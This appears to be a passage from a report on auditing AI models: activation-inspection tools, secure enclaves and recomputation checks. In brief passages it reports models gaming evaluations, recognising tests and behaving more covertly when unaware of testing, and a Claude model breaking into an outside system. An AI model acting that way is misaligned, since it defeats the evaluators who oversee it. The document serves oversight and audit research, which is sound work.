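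Engines also save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it, in what Nvidia calls a CUDA graph. The replay skips the Python code, including any hooks in it, so Goodfire turned the recordings off. It lost little speed, because CUDA graphs mainly help with generating new tokens and Goodfire was only running the model over existing text. An auditor who wants to read activations while a model generates its reasoning would lose more. JAX has a similar difficulty on any chip. A compiled JAX function normally returns only the values its author listed as outputs, so reading another activation usually means editing the function and compiling it again.

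Batching can cause a worse problem. To keep the GPU busy, an engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and splits long prompts into pieces. The activations come out in the same mixed order, so the tool has to work out which token each one belongs to. If it gets this wrong, the program won't crash, and the auditor may unknowingly study activations from a different prompt.

Splitting a model over several chips creates another pitfall, because each chip may hold only part of a layer's result. Goodfire avoided it by reading the "residual stream", the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. It did so just after the chips had combined their results, when each chip had a complete copy.

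The standard version of vLLM offers no way to read or change these internal values, as *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) points out, but several plug-ins now do. The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* puts PyTorch hooks inside the engine, tracks which tokens belong to which request, and supports the common ways of splitting a model across chips. The institute wanted to study very large models because researchers had found signs that GLM-5 was gaming evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognized when it was being evaluated, but had not found such signs in smaller models.

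When the institute's developers read one layer of a 30-billion-weight model on a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's transformers library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, another popular tool. It was only about 20% slower than vLLM without inspection. It was also 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version, though a provisional NNsight update eliminated that lead on one GPU. The developers tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster they used for the comparison, so other people may see a smaller advantage.

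With vLLM-Lens, running three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations) over 371 samples took less than four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights. The test ran on 16 H100 GPUs and needed about 1.2 GPU-hours, not counting the time to load the model. Size is therefore no longer a good reason not to look inside an open-weight model, at least for an auditor who can rent Nvidia GPUs. However, vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, so an auditor who wants to study attention has to extend it or use a different tool.

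### TransformerLens, NNsight and DeepMind's JAX tools

Google DeepMind's researchers, who work with JAX and TPUs, have released their own inspection tools, Penzai and Mishax, which access a model's internals differently from the PyTorch tools.

| Tool | Works with | How it reaches activations | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | PyTorch | Converts the model to a standard layout with built-in access points | Only transformer language models |
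| NNsight | PyTorch | Wraps the modules of an existing model | Needs a PyTorch version of the model |
| vLLM-Lens | PyTorch, inside vLLM | Adds hooks to the running engine | Only the residual stream |
| Penzai | JAX | Represents the model as a structure whose parts the user can view and replace | Needs a Penzai version of the model |
| Mishax | Python model code, such as JAX | Patches the model's source code from outside | The user must have and understand that code |

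TransformerLens's standard layout lets a researcher reuse one experiment on several families of models. But somebody has to write the conversion for each family, and loading takes longer. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the 8-billion-weight Llama, compared with 6 seconds for NNsight. Once the model had loaded, both took about a third of a second to copy activations from one run into another.

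An NNsight experiment won't run in Penzai, because it consists of PyTorch operations and refers to PyTorch modules. Somebody who knows both frameworks could easily rewrite the three-number example in JAX, but moving a collection of tested probes and attacks would take much more work, and the auditor would then have to check that each one still measured the same thing.

The results of research are often easier to move than the tools. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. DeepMind trained them on TPUs, but PyTorch users can download and run them, because a finished autoencoder is only a few arrays and a short calculation. If x is the model's activation, the autoencoder computes

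z = Wx + b

sets every entry of z that falls below a learned threshold to zero, and calls the result f. The entries of f are the features. It then rebuilds an approximation of the original activation as Vf + c.

For the smallest Gemma 2 model, x has 2,304 numbers. An autoencoder with 16,384 features therefore has about 75 million weights, almost all of them in the matrices W and V, and fits easily on a laptop. Rounding differences between chips could switch a feature on or off if its value is very close to the threshold, but this should rarely change a conclusion. DeepMind released a second collection, for Gemma 3, in December 2025.

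Gemma Scope worked across frameworks partly because Google had also released Gemma's weights and a PyTorch version of the model was available. Autoencoders for Gemini, Google's closed model, would be useless to outsiders without access to Gemini's activations.

### What outsiders have seen inside closed models

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits in 2024, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

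Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) calls for evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning and a version of the model whose awareness of tests they can turn down. Its best evidence comes from Anthropic staff who studied the company's Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and other readings of its activations indicated unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An outside evaluator with only the text would have missed most of this awareness.

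Apollo itself ran a related experiment in a joint project with OpenAI, editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This required more than ordinary API access, but it involved text, not activations.

The UK AI Security Institute started with black-box methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers its first year, lists question sets, agent tasks, attempts by experts to provoke bad behavior, and studies of human users. A later post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, says Anthropic and OpenAI provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. So at least some of the tools came from the companies, but the post doesn't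 mention activations.

The institute has also run its own code next to a model whose weights Anthropic kept private, in a trial that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes. The nonprofit OpenMined set up a secure enclave, and once it was ready the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial is some evidence that outside code can run beside private weights. But the code only ran a black-box test, feeding the model questions about biology, so the trial did not show whether an inspection tool would work there.

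Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR more direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than outside evaluators had received before. In October Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

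This kind of access can change what evaluators are able to say. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's written report. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

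Outsiders can be useful without reading a model's activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a set that their own search had missed. It included a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real outside system during a test.

These accounts are mostly about permission, confidentiality and security, and none mentions a framework or chip as an obstacle. This is weak evidence that lock-in isn't the main problem, because none of them describes outsiders attaching a tool to a closed model.

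Evaluators with employee-level access might not need their own tools if the company lent them its internal ones. Bringing vLLM-Lens would be harder for the UK institute because the tool depends on vLLM. A company with a private inference engine would need new hooks even if its model was in PyTorch and ran on Nvidia GPUs.

### An interface that the developer provides

A developer could avoid most of these problems by offering outside auditors something like NDIF for its closed models. The auditor would ask for "the residual stream after layer 40", and the developer's software would find it on whatever stack the model ran on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to support their system while keeping the weights secret.

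The hardest design choice is how much freedom to give the auditor. A fixed menu of measurements is easy to secure but limits what auditors can examine. If auditors can instead submit a graph of operations, as in NNsight, they can define new measurements or their own loss functions for fine-tuning. The same graph could run on several stacks if the developer translated each operation.

An auditor who could freely edit a model's internal values could copy its weights. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If the auditor can replace that list with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the output is one column of the matrix. Recovering a matrix with 16,384 columns would take 16,384 such lists, and a single long prompt could hold them all, one per token.

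A limit on the data that leaves the building would protect fairly well against someone copying the model. At five megabytes a day, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take more than 400 years. The same limit would allow 2.5 million two-byte probe scores a day, but only about 150 full activation vectors from a model as wide as the largest Llama. Auditors would have to do most of their analysis inside the developer's system, so being able to send in their own code or graphs would matter more.

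### Checking that the values are true

An auditor who can't inspect the machine running a model needs to check that the activations it returns are correct. Bugs are probably a bigger danger than fraud, because a batching or sharding mistake can easily mix up activations. A simple check is to send the same prompt alone and then alongside many others. Its activations should match apart from rounding.

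The auditor can also test the interface by copying activations between two prompts, A and B, that have the same number of tokens. The auditor reads the residual stream after layer 40 for every token of A, then runs B and writes A's values in at the same point. Every later layer then receives the same input as it did for A, so the scores for the next token should match A's. If the interface had returned values from the wrong layer or the wrong request, the scores would almost certainly differ.

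Gradients need a different test. Let s(x) be the model's score for some token when a layer's activation is x, and let g be the gradient that the interface returns. The auditor picks a direction v, pushes the activation a small distance ε each way, and checks that

(s(x + εv) − s(x − εv)) / 2ε ≈ g · v

If g · v is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the two scores should differ by 0.1. But near 20, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding could hide or exaggerate the difference. The auditor should ask for the calculation in 32 bits, or try several larger values of ε.

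An open-weight model makes a good reference. For example, Google could offer Gemma through the same interface as Gemini, and the auditor could run Gemma independently in PyTorch and compare the activations layer by layer. This would test the interface's software on Google's chips without exposing anything secret. The test would be less convincing if Gemini used special kernels that Gemma didn't.

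All of these checks could still pass if the developer had put a different, better-behaved model behind the interface. The auditor can compare text from the interface with text from the public service, using tests like the one by Gao and colleagues, but these tests can miss small changes. They also work poorly when the auditor's version lacks safety filters or refusal training, since it is supposed to answer differently from the one customers use.

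## Secure hardware and repeated computation as ways to check a model

An auditor who tests only a developer's interface can't be sure which model is behind it. Researchers have proposed two ways to get better evidence without giving the auditor the weights. In one, the developer's private model and the auditor's private test run together in an enclave, a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a record of what ran. In the other, the developer logs its computations, and someone repeats a sample of them to see whether the results match. In 2026, outside evaluators tested a closed model in an enclave using an Nvidia GPU, apparently for the first time. Repeating computations is less developed, and it is hardest when the original and repeated computations run on different chips.

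### From loading to a signed result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an enclave audit that works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a software package that both sides have agreed on. It creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key that never leaves it.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It signs the hash and the public key with a secret key that belongs to the chip's vendor. The signed statement is called an attestation.
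3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
4. If it matches, the developer encrypts the weights and loads them into the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The company that owns the machine can't read any of it.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the software, and produces one overall result.
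6. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the model, code and questions. The enclave publishes this record in a public log and shuts down, which erases its memory.

The record shows that a particular model file got a certain score, but customers might be using a different file. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose running the public service in enclaves too. Each enclave would load only a model whose hash matched the audited model's, and would sign every answer. This would stop a developer from switching models after an audit, but the developer would need enough chips with enclaves to serve all its customers.

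### A prototype without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which used CPUs but no GPU. Memory was limited, so they compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU; a news summary test; and ToxicChat, which contains real messages from chatbot users, most of them harmless. For comparison, they repeated the tests without an enclave on two CPU setups and an Nvidia L40S GPU.

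| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than the same four CPU cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token, mostly because it needed a larger rented machine. Moving from a GPU to a CPU raised the cost far more than adding the enclave did. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that figure fits the four cores without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

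The enclave ran at 1.84 tokens per second, about as slow as DeepSeek V4 on AMD's chips on launch day. At that speed, a long answer would have taken hours.

The enclave's MMLU score was also 7.5 points below the GPU's, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to 4-bit compression and a shorter text limit. They suggest that a developer could have the compressed model audited and then release the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from it. An auditor shouldn't accept this as a test of the full model, because the attestation would prove where the compressed model came from, not that the two behave alike.

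### Enclave audits on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's recent GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of the slowdown. The GPU works with an enclave on the CPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, so the remaining delay comes mainly from the encrypted traffic.

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic rehearsed this arrangement in a 2024 trial. Anthropic treated the model's weights as private, although the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download. The test set had five rows. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the joint session took 28 minutes. Loading the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and agreeing on what to run took nearly all the rest.

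In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google pilot in which both Google and the evaluators had real secrets. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

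Lock-in caused a problem even with secure enclaves. An enclave keeps secrets only if the software inside doesn't leak them, so each side needs to know what the other's code does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposed letting a company black out parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions from open frameworks such as JAX and PyTorch. None of the approved functions could send data out of the enclave.

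Gemini's code also used Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the pilot. AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it couldn't inspect some of the code or check it against the approved list. The chip could prove which code was running, but AVERI had to trust Google that the hidden parts wouldn't leak AVERI's prompts. A model built entirely from standard framework functions would have avoided this problem.

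Google ran Gemini on a single Nvidia H100 for the pilot, although it trains its models on TPUs. Trask and colleagues don't report comparing Gemini's answers on the H100 with those that customers get.

An enclave can also make an unfamiliar stack harder to work with, because it turns off debugging tools and remote logins. PySyft, the OpenMined software that managed the pilot, helps somewhat by letting a developer share a mock model with the same interface as the real one, so the auditor can test code on it first.

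Inspection tools work in enclaves too. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the UK institute's vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200s supplied by the company Tinfoil. The enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7% and use with vLLM-Lens by 33%, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) wrote for Tinfoil.

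The difference comes from CUDA graphs, the recordings of GPU operations that vLLM-Lens has to turn off. Without them, the CPU sends the GPU many more separate instructions, and the enclave encrypts each one. But in another set of timings, turning off the graphs made a run take about three and a half times as long even without an enclave, so most of the slowdown came from the inspection tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the graphs off only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet tried.

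The US government's CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on March 27, 2026, to work on evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no chip or model, and NIST listed no results from the work in early December. OpenMined also has a two-year, $10.9 million grant for enclave tests of frontier models, according to the foundation Good Ventures.

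### Support on other chips

Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 can run in this protected mode alongside Intel processors, according to IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*. The slowdown is tolerable for an audit, though estimates of it differ. Nvidia reports minimal overhead in its own tests on Blackwell GPUs. Phala, a cloud company that specializes in enclaves, measured performance losses on the B300 of 13% to 22% for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models.

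Model size is a bigger limit, because the largest closed models may not fit in an enclave. Pour Demain's test shows that an enclave can cover a whole server of eight GPUs, and a server like that could also hold DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Trask and colleagues still list enclaves that span many servers as future work.

Google was describing enclaves for TPUs as future work in October 2025, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post. Google's choice of an Nvidia GPU for Gemini ten months later suggests that TPU enclaves still weren't ready for an audit. Nobody appears to have published an enclave audit on Trainium, Ascend or AMD's GPUs either. (AMD's CPUs do have enclaves, and the 2024 trial paired one with an Nvidia GPU.)

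Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that engineers can connect an accelerator without its own enclave to an enclave on the CPU. But an accelerator without attestation features can't sign a statement about itself, so the auditor would probably have to rely more on the cloud company.

A developer that uses TPUs or Trainium would therefore probably have to move its model to Nvidia GPUs for an enclave audit. The auditor would get proof of what ran on the GPUs, but would still need to find out whether the model behaves the same way on the developer's usual chips.

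### Who holds the keys

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip vendor. The vendor builds secret numbers into each chip and certifies the keys derived from them. Anyone who obtained those secrets could sign a false attestation. The lowest-level firmware is also closed, so an auditor can check which version is running but can't read its code.

Trask and colleagues reply that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one auditor, and that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. The need for collusion is reassuring when the two are separate companies with little to gain from cheating, but less so for Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon is both the cloud company and the chip manufacturer.

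In the Gemini pilot, Intel and Nvidia made the chips, but Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its public code, because the build requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and plan to work on them.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several vendors, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model's weights or the audit questions.

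The technology is also young. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a WhatsApp service that uses AMD's enclaves and Nvidia's GPUs. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Census Labs' *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reviews A3 machines, the type used in the Gemini pilot. The basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but the reviewers criticized firmware without public source code and the reliance on vendor-run services. The underlying design seems sound, but each system that uses it needs its own security review.

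### Repeating part of a log

Recomputation can check a model's work without relying on the signature of the chip that originally ran it. The developer logs each prompt and answer, along with the model's hash, the settings, the chip and the software. The auditor picks entries at random, and a trusted machine reruns them. The weights can stay on the developer's premises if both sides physically secure that machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small clusters secured this way.

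The auditor needs to check only a small sample. If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the entries and the auditor repeats n of them, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a log's entries are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however long the log is. As with LLM-42, checking finished text also takes less computing time than generating it.

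Recomputation can't reveal work that the developer left out of the log. Baker and colleagues propose looking for such work by comparing a data center's measured power use with the computing that the developer has declared.

An auditor who reruns a computation generally needs the same type of chip, the same kernels and the same batch layout to match the original output exactly, because all three affect rounding. The developer has to log which requests shared a batch, or use batch-invariant kernels, which are slower. An auditor with a different chip usually has to accept small differences in the output.

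### How much difference to allow

An auditor could rerun the model and accept a logged token if it was the top choice, or if the top choice was no more than 10% more likely. This rule would sometimes reject honest output. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, one setup chose "have", but on another, "know" was 13% more likely than "have", so an auditor using the second setup would reject the first setup's token.

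A wider tolerance would let such cases through, but even the 10% rule gives a dishonest developer some freedom to choose which answer to log. Cooper and colleagues found a runner-up that close at about 1% of positions, or about ten in a 1,000-token answer. With two acceptable tokens at each, about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different answers would pass. A developer could search them for one that refuses a dangerous request and log that instead of the real answer. A wide tolerance could also let through a compressed copy of the model, if compression changes the probabilities only slightly more than a new GPU does.

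Counting mismatches over many answers would catch some of this tampering. By the earlier rough estimate, a switch between two GPUs changes the top token at about 0.3% of positions, or 300 in 100,000. A developer who chose freely at every near-tie would differ from the auditor's top token at about 500, far more than chance would explain. But tampering with a few important answers could still go unnoticed.

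In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way to get exactly the same results on different GPUs. Their method was for training, but the principle is general. Both machines calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after each step. Their unrounded results differ only very slightly, so they nearly always round to the same number. Results close to a rounding boundary can round differently, so the developer records which way it rounded them.

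For example, if the developer's machine gets 2.4999 and rounds to a whole number, it records "down" and continues with 2. The auditor's machine might get 2.5001, which would normally round to 3, but it follows the record and also continues with 2, so the small difference doesn't affect the next step. The auditor should reject a "down" for a result such as 2.9, because ordinary rounding differences are too small to explain it.

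This method is much stricter than a tolerance on the final answer, but it takes more resources. For a model that normally runs in 16 bits, the extra digits could require calculating in 32 bits, which Yuan and colleagues found doubles memory use and running time. The developer also has to run the model this way from the start and keep the rounding record, so the auditor can't apply the method to old logs. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on three types of Nvidia GPU, so it is unclear how well it would work between an Nvidia GPU and a TPU.

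### Fleets with several kinds of chip

A company such as Anthropic, which serves Claude on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, would be harder to check by either method. Three reports from 2025 discuss hardware that could verify how developers use large numbers of chips. They are mainly about regulation and international agreements, so some of their proposals go well beyond what an ordinary audit needs.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the variety of chips and networks as an open problem and call for methods that can adapt to it. Baker and colleagues suggest placing some checks outside the accelerator. Devices that both sides have inspected could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Engineers could add these to existing machines, including those whose chips have weak security. But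 Baker and colleagues list analysing this data as an unsolved problem, and the power-sensor approach would probably still need separate trusted clusters to repeat some of the work.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explicitly aim for compatibility with different accelerators. They propose replacing the network card, through which data enters and leaves an accelerator, with one that contains a secure processor. The processor would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules, so the accelerator itself would not need to be trusted. Companies other than the chipmaker might be able to build it.

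Building the checks into the accelerator would be more secure but less portable, because each manufacturer would have to redesign its chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, from when a manufacturer starts work. They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but even if work had started when they published in April 2025, their shortest estimate would miss that date by more than a year.

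An ordinary audit could probably use a simpler method. Since the log records which chip produced each answer, the developer could keep one trusted machine with each type of chip for repeating the work. The auditor could then require near-exact matches on each type instead of allowing a tolerance wide enough to cover all of them.
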